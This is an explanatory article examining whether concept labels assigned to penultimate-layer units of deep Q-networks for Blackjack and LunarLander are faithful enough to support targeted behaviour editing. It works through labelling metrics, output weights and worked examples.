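# Can concept explanations of a Q-network's penultimate layer be trusted for changing its behaviour?

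## The question and the network it is asked about

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each available action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The network computes these estimates through layers of units, but a person who inspects the units sees only numbers. Some researchers have therefore tried to label each unit with a readable concept, such as "the player's hand is 17 or more". If the labels are right, a reader can see what the network responds to, and might be able to change the agent's behaviour by changing a unit.

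Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) study networks that play Blackjack and land a simulated spacecraft in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, they conclude that someone who knows the concepts can systematically manipulate the network's behaviour. In a later version, revised and retitled, they ask whether the explanations are "faithful enough to enable targeted behavior manipulation". The answer depends on what "faithful" means, and defining it requires knowing how a Q-network gets from a state to an action.

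### States, rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks one action from a fixed set. The environment then returns a number called the reward, along with a new state. A run from a starting state to an ending is called an episode. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the episode. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

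The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that had the true Q-values would only need to take the action with the highest one, called the greedy action. In practice, it has to estimate them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated them with a neural network that took an Atari game's screen as input, and they named it the deep Q-network (DQN).

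Their training procedure adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the network's estimate for an action and a target. The target is the reward the agent received plus γ times the highest Q-value that the network, with slightly older weights, gives in the following state. During training, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise, so that it also reaches states that greedy actions alone would never lead to. In these Atari runs, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

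The training error depends only on the Q-values, so nothing in it favours hidden units that match concepts a person would recognise. A unit may still come to match such a concept because the concept helps predict reward, but showing this requires evidence from the particular trained network.

### The layer before the output

A DQN is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes each sum through a simple function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network of Mnih and colleagues takes four stacked greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input. Two convolutional layers scan the frames for local patterns, followed by a layer of 256 ReLU units and an output layer with one Q-value for each action. The output layer has no ReLU, so the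 Q-values are plain weighted sums. The network computes all of them in a single pass, whereas some earlier designs took the action as a second input and had to run once per action.

The last step of the computation is short enough to write out:

Q(s, a) = bₐ + Σᵢ wₐᵢ φᵢ(s)

Here φᵢ(s) is the activation of unit i in the penultimate layer, after the ReLU, when the network receives state s. The output weight wₐᵢ multiplies that activation in the sum for action a, and bₐ is a constant for that action. A positive activation raises or lowers each action's Q-value depending on the sign of the unit's weight for that action, while a zero activation has no effect.

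People study the penultimate layer largely because of this simplicity. The Q-values depend on the state only through these activations, so two states that produce the same activations also get the same Q-values. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the activations, and comparing the Q-values gives the action. A unit two layers earlier affects the Q-values through many later units, each with its own ReLU, so no single weight gives the size of its effect.

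Researchers have studied DQNs through this layer almost since DQNs were introduced. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded the last hidden layer's 512 activations for 120,000 game states and mapped them with t-SNE, which places states with similar activations close together. They credit Mnih and colleagues (2015) with the idea of applying t-SNE to a DQN's activations. They then coloured the map by features of the game and inspected the clusters by hand. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out a wall of bricks, they found a region that the agent enters and does not leave until it has carved a tunnel through the left side of the wall.

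Their results for Seaquest are closer to the present question. In this game, a submarine shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for air. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. Yet the network's value estimates did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach, and in some states the agent shot at divers as if they were enemies. The layer therefore carried information about divers, but someone who saw only the map would have guessed wrongly about how the network used it. Zahavy and colleagues described patterns across the whole layer and observed the activations without altering them. The newer work assigns concepts to single units and proposes to use those concepts for control.

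### Blackjack and LunarLander

Jiang and colleagues test their method on two small tasks from Gymnasium, a public library of reinforcement learning environments. In both, the network receives a short list of numbers instead of an image, which makes it easy to define concepts exactly.

In Blackjack the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The Farama Foundation's *Blackjack* page defines the state as three values: the player's current sum, the dealer's one visible card (1 to 10, where 1 is an ace), and whether the player holds a usable ace, meaning one that can count as 11 without taking the hand over 21. For example, (20, 9, 0) is a hand of 20 against a dealer's nine with no usable ace. The player can hit, which means taking another card, or stick, which means stopping, after which the dealer draws until reaching 17 or more. The reward comes only when the hand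 ends and is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Sums run from 4 to 21, and a usable ace requires a sum of at least 12, so there are only 280 possible states, and a researcher can check a claim about this network on every one.

LunarLander is a continuous control problem in which a lander starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push and has to come to rest on a pad at coordinates (0, 0). According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, the state has eight variables: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. The version used with a Q-network has four actions: do nothing, or fire the left orientation engine, the main engine or the right orientation engine. The reward at each step increases as the lander gets closer to the pad, slows down and becomes more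 upright. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of firing subtracts 0.3 points for the main engine or 0.03 for a side engine. A crash subtracts 100 points, a safe landing adds 100, and a score of at least 200 counts as a solution. The episode ends when the lander crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest.

One decision can have a larger effect on what follows in LunarLander than in Blackjack. Sticking ends a Blackjack hand at once. In LunarLander, every engine burst changes the craft's position and velocity at the next decision, so a single changed action can send it down a different path.

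Jiang and colleagues describe their networks as three fully connected layers with 64 hidden units each, and they interpret the second hidden layer. They also list weights that run directly from that layer to the actions, which fits if the third layer is the output. On that reading the Blackjack network has 128 output weights, 64 for each action, and the LunarLander network has 256. (They trained a further agent for a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, using a method called PPO that involves no Q-network.)

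Unit 28 of the Blackjack network is an example of the Q-value formula in use. Its label is "the sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21", which a search found to be the logical formula that best matches the states where the unit is active. Its output weights are 0.371 for sticking and 0.157 for hitting. In the state (20, 9, 0) its activation is 2.044, so it adds about 0.76 to the Q-value of sticking and about 0.32 to that of hitting. In the state (14, 9, 0) its reported activation is −1.030. A ReLU cannot output a negative number, so the reported values were probably recorded before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the unit's activation in this state is zero and it adds nothing to either Q-value.

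### Three claims in the word "faithful"

Someone who calls the label of unit 28 faithful may mean one of three things. The claim about fit is that the unit is active when the hand is 17 or more, and inactive otherwise. The claim about influence is that the unit pushes the network towards sticking when it is active. The claim about control is that changing the unit's activation changes the agent's behaviour in the way the label predicts. A person who wants to steer the agent needs the claim about control, which is the hardest of the three to establish.

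Published work uses the word in more than one of these senses. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, define faithfulness as whether a concept captures a unit's underlying function, and measure it by the similarity between the concept and the unit's activation. Their example of a failure is one of fit, in which a unit in a chest X-ray model supposedly detects lung opacity but actually responds to hospital-specific markings. Their guarantees bound the gap between the similarity measured on a sample and the true similarity, but do not cover the unit's effect on the output.

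Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. An input-based explanation describes which inputs make a unit active, while an output-based explanation describes how the network's output changes when the unit's activation changes. They call these "different problems" that may need different methods, and say an ideal account would cover both, possibly with a different explanation for each. Evidence from language models suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares ways of describing a model's internal features. When the test concerns a feature's effect on the output, descriptions based on that effect typically beat those from MaxAct, a widely used method that works from the inputs that activate the feature most. The output-based descriptions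 often do slightly worse when the test concerns what activates the feature.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the consistent relationship between a concept holding, a unit being active and the network choosing an action validates their interpretations. But such a relationship can also hold for a unit that has no part in the choice. Suppose a Blackjack network has only two penultimate units, A and B, and each has activation 1 when the player's sum is 17 or more and 0 otherwise. Unit A has an output weight of 0.2 for both sticking and hitting. Unit B has output weights of 0.8 for sticking and −0.6 for hitting. The constants are −0.5 for sticking and −0.2 for hitting.

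| Case | Unit A | Unit B | Q(stick) | Q(hit) | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum is 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | stick |
| Sum changed from 20 to 14 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | hit |
| Sum still 20, A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | stick |
| Sum still 20, B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | hit |

The label "17 or more" fits unit A perfectly. But A raises both Q-values by the same amount, so it doesn't favour either action, and the agent still sticks on 20 by the same margin when A is set to zero. The claim about fit is therefore true of A, but the claims about influence and control are false.

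A could also influence the network without controlling the agent's action. If A's weight for sticking were 0.3 instead of 0.2, A would push the network towards sticking by 0.1. But setting A to zero would leave sticking 1.1 ahead, so the agent would still stick.

The table also contains two kinds of experiment. Changing the sum from 20 to 14 is an input intervention, in which the experimenter alters the state that the network receives and lets every unit respond. Setting A to zero while the sum stays at 20 is a unit intervention, in which the experimenter fixes the activation of a chosen unit and leaves the input alone. Oikarinen and colleagues also formulate the output-based problem as a unit intervention, replacing one unit's activation with a chosen number while the other units in the layer keep the values that the input gave them.

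An experimenter who ran only the input intervention and watched only unit A would see the concept stop holding, A drop to zero and the action switch from stick to hit. These observations all agree with the label, even though B alone causes the switch. The input intervention shows that the network as a whole responds to the player's sum, but finding out which unit produces that response requires changing A and B separately. Such a unit intervention can put the layer into a state that never occurs in play, because no hand of cards produces A = 0 together with B = 1 in this network.

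## How a unit is given a concept, and how well the label fits

A program labels a unit by searching through candidate formulas. How far a reader can trust the chosen formula to describe the unit depends on the concepts the search can use, the rule for counting the unit as active, and the score used to compare formulas.

### Building the vocabulary

The search starts from atomic concepts, functions that return 1 if a state has some property and 0 otherwise. In Blackjack, Jiang and colleagues use one concept for each possible player sum, one for each dealer card, and two for having or lacking a usable ace. Concepts for LunarLander are harder to define because six of its variables are continuous and someone has to choose where "high" or "fast" begins.

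In the February 2025 version of their paper, they made these decisions by hand, with six regions for horizontal position, seven for vertical position, and further intervals for the velocities and angles. In the later version, a program cuts each variable by variance reduction, a criterion commonly used to grow regression trees. It looks for cuts that separate states the agent values highly from states it values less. For a variable cut into K intervals, the standard formula is:

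ΔVar = Var(V) − Σₖ (nₖ / n) Var(Vₖ)

Here V is the network's own value estimate over n sampled states, nₖ is the number of those states in interval k, and Var(Vₖ) is the variance of the estimates in that interval. The best cuts leave the least variance within the intervals. Suppose the sample had only four states, at heights 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2, with value estimates of 200, 190, 100 and 90. The total variance is 2,525. A cut between 0.4 and 1.0 leaves a variance of 25 on each side, a reduction of 2,500. A cut between 0.2 and 0.4 reduces the variance by only about 1,008.

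Jiang and colleagues set K = 4, so each continuous variable has three cut points. The formula alone cannot determine K, because allowing another cut never lowers the best achievable reduction. A larger K gives finer concepts, but also more formulas to search and longer labels. With K = 4, the six continuous variables yield 24 interval concepts, and the two leg contacts bring the vocabulary to 26. Because the program cuts each variable separately, it may miss a boundary that matters only in combination with another variable, such as an angle that is dangerous only near the ground.

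### Searching for a formula

To label a unit, the program records the unit's activation in 10,000 sampled states and converts each activation to 1 if it is above zero and to 0 otherwise. Zero is a sensible threshold because a ReLU unit affects the Q-values only when its activation is above zero. The program skips units that are active in at most 5% of the states.

A formula also gives a 1 or a 0 for each state, so the program can compare the two lists. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which researchers working on images usually call intersection over union (IoU):

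J = (states where the unit is active and the label is true) / (states where the unit is active or the label is true)

If a unit is active in 100 states, its label is true in 90, and both hold in 80, then at least one holds in 110 states and the score is 80/110, or 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match.

The program cannot try every formula that a large vocabulary allows, so it uses a beam search. It combines atomic concepts with AND, OR and NOT and keeps the ten formulas with the highest scores. It then builds longer formulas from those ten, keeps the ten best again, and repeats this up to a maximum length of five concepts. The formula with the highest score becomes the label.

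Most of this procedure comes from earlier work on other kinds of network. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues took image classifiers and marked the places in each image where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared those places with regions that people had annotated, and labelled the unit with the concept that overlapped most. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas replaced the single concept with a logical formula. One unit in their image network was labelled "bullring" when only a single concept was allowed. A longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and raised its overlap score from 0.05 to 0.17. Across the network, the mean score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

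Mu and Andreas also labelled units in a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They analysed its penultimate layer with a threshold of zero, about 10,000 examples, a minimum activity of 5% and a beam width of ten. The work on Q-networks uses almost the same settings.

A beam search can miss the best formula because it discards low-scoring short formulas, even ones whose longer versions would have scored best. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built an algorithm that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions on its form. They found that 10–40% of the labels from earlier beam searches on image networks were suboptimal when concepts overlapped. Concepts also overlap in LunarLander, where a lander can be high, fast and tilted at the same time. But by La Rosa and Gilpin's counting method,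 LunarLander's 26 concepts and three connectives give only about 650 million formulas of up to five concepts, so an exhaustive search is feasible and would guarantee finding the best one.

### The labels found

In the later version, some LunarLander labels have very high scores. Unit 19's label, "both legs touch the ground", scores 0.984, and unit 41's label, about high altitude or speed, scores 0.999. Unit 9's label scores 0.840. For the Blackjack labels, the last column below gives the share of the 280 possible states in which each label is true, counting every state once.

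| Blackjack unit | Label | Jaccard score | Share of possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | sum is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 40% |
| 6 | sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 89% |
| 13 | sum is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 18% |
| 60 | 20 without a usable ace, or 21 against a ten | 0.60 | 4% |

The label of unit 60 is ambiguous because Jiang and colleagues print it without brackets, as "no ace AND 20 OR 21 AND dealer's ten". The reading in the table follows the usual convention, in which AND binds more tightly than OR, and covers 12 states. In their discussion, they describe the unit as handling hands of 20 or 21 without an ace against a dealer's ten, which covers only two states.

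A similar problem affects LunarLander. Jiang and colleagues define Y4, the top interval for height, as y above 0.91 in their text but as y above 1.37 in their table of thresholds. States with heights between those values count as Y4 only under the first definition, so anyone testing a label that contains Y4 would need to know which definition is right.

All these scores come from layers of 64 units. When Jiang and colleagues trained wider networks, the mean Jaccard score fell, possibly because a wider layer spreads a concept over more units. So the scores for small networks are a poor guide to how well the method would label units in a large one.

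### What a high score can hide

A Jaccard score ignores the states in which the unit is inactive and the label is false. This is useful for a unit that is rarely active, because a label cannot score well just by being false most of the time. It does not prevent a label that is true in most states from scoring well on a unit that is active in most states.

A formula that is true in every state has a score exactly equal to the unit's firing rate, the share of states in which the unit is active. This is because both hold in exactly the states where the unit is active, and at least one holds in the whole sample. Such formulas are easy to write in both vocabularies. Two examples are "Has a usable ace OR has no usable ace" and the four height intervals joined by OR.

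Suppose a unit is active in 9,500 of 10,000 states, a firing rate of 95%. The table compares three possible labels.

| Label | States where it is true | Of these, unit active | Jaccard score | Correlation with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True in every state | 10,000 | 9,500 | 0.950 | undefined |
| Excludes 100 states that have nothing to do with the unit | 9,900 | 9,405 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Excludes 300 of the 500 inactive states and no others | 9,700 | 9,500 | 0.979 | 0.77 |

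The second label contains no information about the unit and still scores 0.94. The third identifies most of the states in which the unit switches off, yet it scores only about 0.04 more. For a unit that is active in 5% of states, a formula that is always true would score 0.05, so a score of 0.94 would be strong evidence that the label fits. Jiang and colleagues exclude units that are rarely active but set no upper limit on activity. A reader would therefore also need to know how often unit 41 is active to interpret its score of 0.999.

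The same issue arises with unit 6 in Blackjack, whose label is true for any hand except 9, 10 or 11. If every possible state counted equally, a score of 0.89 would require the unit to be active in at least 79% of states. A formula that is always true would then score at least 0.79. It could not have scored more than 0.89, or the search would have preferred it. So the label of unit 6 improves on an empty formula by at most 0.10. Unit 17 has the same score, but its label is true in only 40% of the states, and an empty formula could score no more than 0.45 for it. (The sampled states do not all count equally, since 10,000 draws from 280 possible states must contain many repeats. The exact figures will differ, but the contrast is large.)

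Unit 6's label does contain some information. Excluding a group of hands raises the score only if the unit is inactive in more than about half of them, so the unit is mostly inactive when the player holds 9, 10 or 11. A fairer test would compare those hands with the states in which the unit is inactive. Under the same assumption of equal counting, that score would be between 0.36 and 0.52, a modest fit that cannot be seen from the published 0.89.

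Mu and Andreas found the same effect. They show four example units from their language network and mark the one with the highest score, 0.586, as "unclear". Its formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to lack three particular words, which is true of a great many sentence pairs. The other three units have recognisable functions, such as responding to verbs like "sitting", and score between 0.118 and 0.239.

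Two sanity checks designed to catch bad metrics can miss this problem. Oikarinen and colleagues applied them to 18 ways of scoring labels. The missing-labels test takes a correct label and randomly makes it false in half of the inputs where it was true. The extra-labels test randomly makes the correct label true in enough other inputs to double the number where it is true. A usable metric should give a lower score in both tests. Many common metrics fail, but the Jaccard score, F1-score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and area under the precision-recall curve pass both.

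The theoretical tests by Oikarinen and colleagues cover units that are active in 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs. The extra-labels test doubles the number of inputs where a label is true, so it cannot be applied to a label that is already true in more than half of them. For a correct label at the top of the tested range, doubling lowers the Jaccard score from 1 to about 0.5. But when a unit is active in 95% of states, a label that is true in every state still scores 0.95, only 0.05 below a correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues say that a reliable metric must pass their checks, but that passing them is not sufficient.

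Correlation handles this case better, as the last column of the example shows. It also did best in a second comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, on units whose function was already known. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.877 and the Jaccard score 0.814. They suspect that metrics based on yes-or-no activations do worse because such activations don't record how active each unit is.

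This lost information matters for a Q-network because the output weight multiplies the activation itself. Suppose a unit is active in 1,000 states, at 0.1 in 900 of them and at 5 in the other 100. The 100 strong activations make up about 85% of the unit's total activation, and therefore about 85% of its total contribution to any Q-value. But the Jaccard score counts all 1,000 states equally, so a label that applies in exactly the 900 weakly active states would score 0.9 while missing every strong activation.

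La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argue in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that labelling only the strongest activations creates the opposite problem, because the label leaves out the rest of what a unit responds to. They therefore group a unit's activations into ranges and search for a separate formula for each range. Doing the same for unit 28 could show whether it responds equally to 17 and 20, or mainly to hands on which sticking is an easy choice.

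### Agreement that the method builds in

Some of the fit in LunarLander may come from the way the program builds the vocabulary. It cuts each variable where the network's value estimate changes, and the network computes that estimate from the same penultimate units that the labels are meant to explain. A unit that rises and falls with the value will tend to switch on or off near one of the cuts. So a good fit is not independent evidence that the unit has learned a concept people already use, although cutting this way makes the concepts relevant to the agent, which hand-picked intervals might not be. A simple control would be to repeat the labelling with equally spaced cuts, or with cuts from a separately trained network, and see how far the scores fall.

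The search tries many formulas and reports the highest score on the same states it used to choose the best formula, so some of that score may be luck. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise using separate data to find a label and to evaluate it.

Yan and colleagues give a formula for how large the error can be. For the Jaccard score, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sampled score of every candidate label lies within r of its true score, where

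r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2m) )

Here |C| is the number of candidate formulas and m is the number of sampled states where the unit is active or the label is true. With 650 million candidates, δ = 0.05 and m = 500, r is about 0.15. For a single label chosen in advance, it would be about 0.06. With all the candidates and m = 9,500, r is below 0.04, so sampling error matters most for units that are rarely active. These are worst-case limits, and the typical error should be smaller.

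The formula also assumes the sampled states are independent. Consecutive states in a LunarLander episode resemble each other, so 10,000 of them hold less information than 10,000 independent ones. The problem does not arise in Blackjack, because its 280 states need no sampling.

### One unit, two labels

The two versions of the paper by Jiang and colleagues happen to test how stable the labels are. Both refer to LunarLander units by number and report matching values for a test on unit 5, which suggests that they analyse the same trained network, but some of the labels differ.

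| LunarLander unit | February 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | either leg touches the ground | both legs touch the ground |
| 41 | nearly upright, and the left leg is off the ground | high altitude or speed |

The change in unit 19's label is puzzling because both vocabularies can express both labels. If the network is the same, the difference must come from the sampled states or from the search. The two labels differ only when exactly one leg is on the ground. If the sample contains few such states, "either leg" and "both legs" will have nearly the same score, and a small change in the sample could reverse their order. But those states may matter most to someone who wants to steer the agent, since a lander with one leg down may still tip over.

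For unit 41 the vocabulary did change, and the two labels appear to have little in common. They may still pick out many of the same states, because a lander that is descending normally is upright, has both legs in the air, and is either high up or moving. The unit could be responding to something like "still in flight", for which neither vocabulary has a concept. Mu and Andreas describe a similar case in their image network, where a unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" actually detected vertical rails. The data had no annotations for rails, so the search returned the closest combination of the concepts available.

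Labels that fit the same states can still lead to different predictions. Tilting the lander should switch unit 41 off if the first label is right, but should make no difference while the lander stays high if the second is right. A score of 0.999 on states from ordinary play cannot distinguish the two labels if the lander is rarely tilted at high altitude, because they then disagree on few of the sampled states.

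Yan and colleagues propose measuring this kind of instability by drawing many new samples from the data and repeating the labelling on each. They then report a set of plausible concepts for the unit instead of a single one. If "either leg" and "both legs" both appeared in the set for unit 19, a reader would know to test the states where the two labels differ before relying on either.

### How labels fare on fresh inputs

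In other kinds of network, tests of labels on newly chosen inputs show how misleading a label's score can be. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined explanations of units in GPT-2 XL, a language model. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4, a stronger model, to write an explanation for each unit, then scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the unit's activation from it.

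Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 units whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each unit, they built one set of sentences containing words that fit the explanation and checked whether the unit was active. They built a second set from text that activated the unit and checked whether the explanation covered it. On average, the unit was active for 64% of the words that fit its explanation (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the words that activated the unit (recall). These averages correspond to a Jaccard score of about 0.39.

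The explanations were far better than chance. Their mean F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random units. But the original score hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones, as its correlation with the F1-score was −0.1 among these 300 units.

Huang and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten text excerpts, five in which the unit was highly active and five chosen at random. The error affects the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". This is very unlikely in a large collection of text, so the explanation can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

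The labels in Q-networks are tested more thoroughly, since the program scores them on 10,000 states instead of ten excerpts. But this scoring can still miss a label that goes wrong only in rare states. To check unit 19 for such errors, an experimenter would collect many states with exactly one leg on the ground, even if these seldom occur in play.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of checking part of the labelling of units in image networks. It treats a label as a hypothesis and tests whether the concept activates the unit. For one unit in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, the most activating images suggested two labels, a curly dense coat and small round beards. The first concept activated the unit at a rate of 0.98 and the second at only 0.26.

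A label also needs to be checked on inputs that do not contain the concept. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examines 64 units and counts a label as confirmed if at least 80% of new images of the concept activate the unit. Thirty-two labels pass, including "snowy mountain" for a unit that was active for 95% of the snowy mountain images but also for 53% of the other images. If snowy mountains made up 1% of a collection, this label would have a Jaccard score of about 0.02, because nearly all of the images that activate the unit would show something else.

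A label can also fit well when the network is reasoning badly. In Mu and Andreas's image network, the model tended to be more accurate when units with high-scoring labels were active, with a correlation of 0.31. In their language network, the correlation was −0.60. There, the units that simple formulas described best had often learned shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such labels as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, or the lack of a label as proof that it does not.

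## How a unit's activation changes the chosen action

A label describes the states in which a unit is active. The activation's effect on the agent's choice depends on the unit's output weights and on how close the agent already was to choosing another action, and the label includes neither. For a unit in the penultimate layer, anyone with the trained network can find both and use simple arithmetic to predict the immediate effect of an edit.

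### When an edit changes the greedy action

Suppose an experimenter changes the activation of unit i by an amount d and leaves the rest of the layer alone. Units in the same layer do not feed into each other, so only one term changes in each weighted sum. Writing w(a, i) for the output weight of unit i for action a, the Q-value of each action changes by w(a, i) × d. If a* was the greedy action before the edit, another action a overtakes it when

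[w(a, i) − w(a*, i)] × d > Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

The left side is how much the edit raises the Q-value of a relative to that of a*. The right side is the action gap between them. If the increase is smaller than the gap, the Q-values change but the agent still chooses a*.

With more than two actions, a also has to beat all the others. Suppose a lander's Q-values are 10.0 for the main engine, 9.8 for the left engine, 9.5 for the right engine and 9.0 for doing nothing, and a unit's weights for these actions are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. Raising the unit's activation by 1 gives Q-values of 10.1, 10.2, 10.4 and 9.1. The left engine overtakes the main engine, but the right engine overtakes both.

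For an edit to several units, the pushes add up:

Σᵢ [w(a, i) − w(a*, i)] × dᵢ > Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

Two edits that each leave the action unchanged can therefore change it together, and two edits that would each change it can cancel out.

An experimenter can also edit an output weight. Adding e to w(a, i) adds e × φᵢ(s) to the Q-value of action a in every state s, where φᵢ(s) is the unit's activation. The effect grows with the unit's activation and is zero where the unit is inactive. An experimenter can change an activation in a single state, but a weight edit persists and affects every state in which the unit is active.

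### Shared and differential weights

Each output weight splits into two parts, the unit's average weight over all the actions and the remainder:

w(a, i) = m(i) + δ(a, i)

The shared part, m(i), raises or lowers every Q-value by the same amount when the unit is active. It changes the network's estimate of how good the state is, but only the differential part, δ(a, i), can change the greedy action. With two actions, subtracting one action's weight from the other's gives the direction and strength of the unit's effect on the choice. The table lists this difference for the five Blackjack units whose weights Jiang and colleagues published.

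| Unit | Label | Weight for sticking | Weight for hitting | Shared part | Stick minus hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | sum is 17 to 21 | 0.371 | 0.157 | 0.264 | +0.214 |
| 6 | sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.078 | −0.189 | −0.056 | +0.267 |
| 60 | 20 without a usable ace, or 21 against a ten | −0.148 | −0.268 | −0.208 | +0.120 |
| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | −0.195 | −0.083 | −0.139 | −0.112 |
| 13 | sum is 6 to 10 | −0.811 | −0.352 | −0.582 | −0.459 |

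Unit 13 has negative weights for both actions, so it lowers both Q-values. It favours hitting because it lowers the value of sticking more than twice as much as the value of hitting. Jiang and colleagues take the negative weights as a sign of "aggressive card-seeking behavior", but two negative weights don't show which action a unit favours. Unit 60 also has two negative weights, and it favours sticking because it lowers the value of hitting more.

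Unit 60 lowers the network's estimate for some of the best hands in the game, possibly because a 20 is worth less against a dealer's ten than against a nine. Zirbel (2001), in *Optimal stopping of Markov chains or How to play Blackjack*, calculates that sticking on 20 wins an average of 0.758 per hand against a nine, but only 0.435 against a ten. If other units respond to the 20 alone, something else must lower the estimate when the dealer shows a ten. On this account, much of what unit 60 does is correct the estimate without changing the chosen action.

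A reader could not have reliably guessed these preferences from the labels. Unit 28, labelled "Sum is 17 to 21", favours sticking, as a reader would expect from its label. But unit 6 pushes harder towards sticking for the same activation, even though its label, "Sum is not 9, 10 or 11", does not resemble a rule for sticking.

Some Q-networks contain this split by design. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the upper part of the network into two streams, each with its own hidden layer of 512 units in the Atari version. One stream outputs a single number V(s) for the value of the state. The other outputs a number A(s, a) for each action, called its advantage. The network combines them as

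Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average advantage of all actions in s)

V(s) and the average advantage are the same for every action, so the advantage stream alone determines the greedy action. Editing a unit in the value stream's hidden layer therefore cannot change what the agent does in the current state, even if the unit's label is perfect.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in the racing game Enduro, the value stream was sensitive to the score and to the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream was not very sensitive to the screen until a car was directly ahead. So "a car is on the horizon" could be an accurate label for a unit that doesn't affect the next steering decision. In an ordinary DQN, the same unit can contribute to both the state's estimated value and the differences between actions, and only its output weights distinguish the two contributions.

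### Switching off three Blackjack units

For each of units 28, 13 and 17, Jiang and colleagues give the activation in one state where the unit's label is true, so we can calculate how much switching the unit off would change the difference between the Q-values of sticking and hitting. They do not give the Q-values themselves, so we don't know how large a change would be needed to switch the action. But we can calculate the true values of sticking and hitting in Blackjack, and a well-trained network's Q-values should be close to them.

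The calculation is easy because the Farama Foundation's version of the game deals from an infinite deck, so earlier cards do not affect the chances of later ones. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (Song, 2026) sets out the method. The value of sticking is the probability of beating the dealer minus the probability of losing. The value of hitting is an average over the next card. A card that takes the hand over 21 counts as −1, and any other card counts as the value of playing the new hand as well as possible.

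Take a hand of 15 without a usable ace against a dealer's nine. Of the thirteen equally likely ranks, seven take the player over 21. The other six lead to hands of 16 to 21, which Zirbel values at −0.509, −0.423, −0.183, 0.288, 0.758 and 0.939 under best play. The value of hitting is the sum of those six numbers minus 7, divided by 13, which is −0.472. Sticking is worth −0.543, so hitting is better by 0.072. (Zirbel's rules also pay a bonus for a two-card 21, but it does not affect any of the hands considered here.)

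The next table shows these true gaps alongside the effect of switching each unit off (setting its activation to zero). A positive gap means that sticking is better. None of the hands has a usable ace.

| Hand, against a nine | Unit switched off | Activation before | True gap, stick minus hit | Change from the edit | Gap after the edit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 2.044 | +1.609 | −0.437 | +1.172 | still stick |
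| 6 | 13 | 2.042 | −0.250 | +0.937 | +0.687 | hit becomes stick |
| 15 | 17 | 1.069 | −0.072 | +0.120 | +0.048 | hit becomes stick |

If the network's Q-values are near the true ones, switching off unit 28 does not stop the agent from sticking on 20. The difference between the Q-values for sticking and hitting is almost four times as large as the change from switching off the unit. The unit's activation would have to fall to about −5.5 to close that difference, but a ReLU cannot output a negative number, so no activation that unit 28 can have would make this agent hit.

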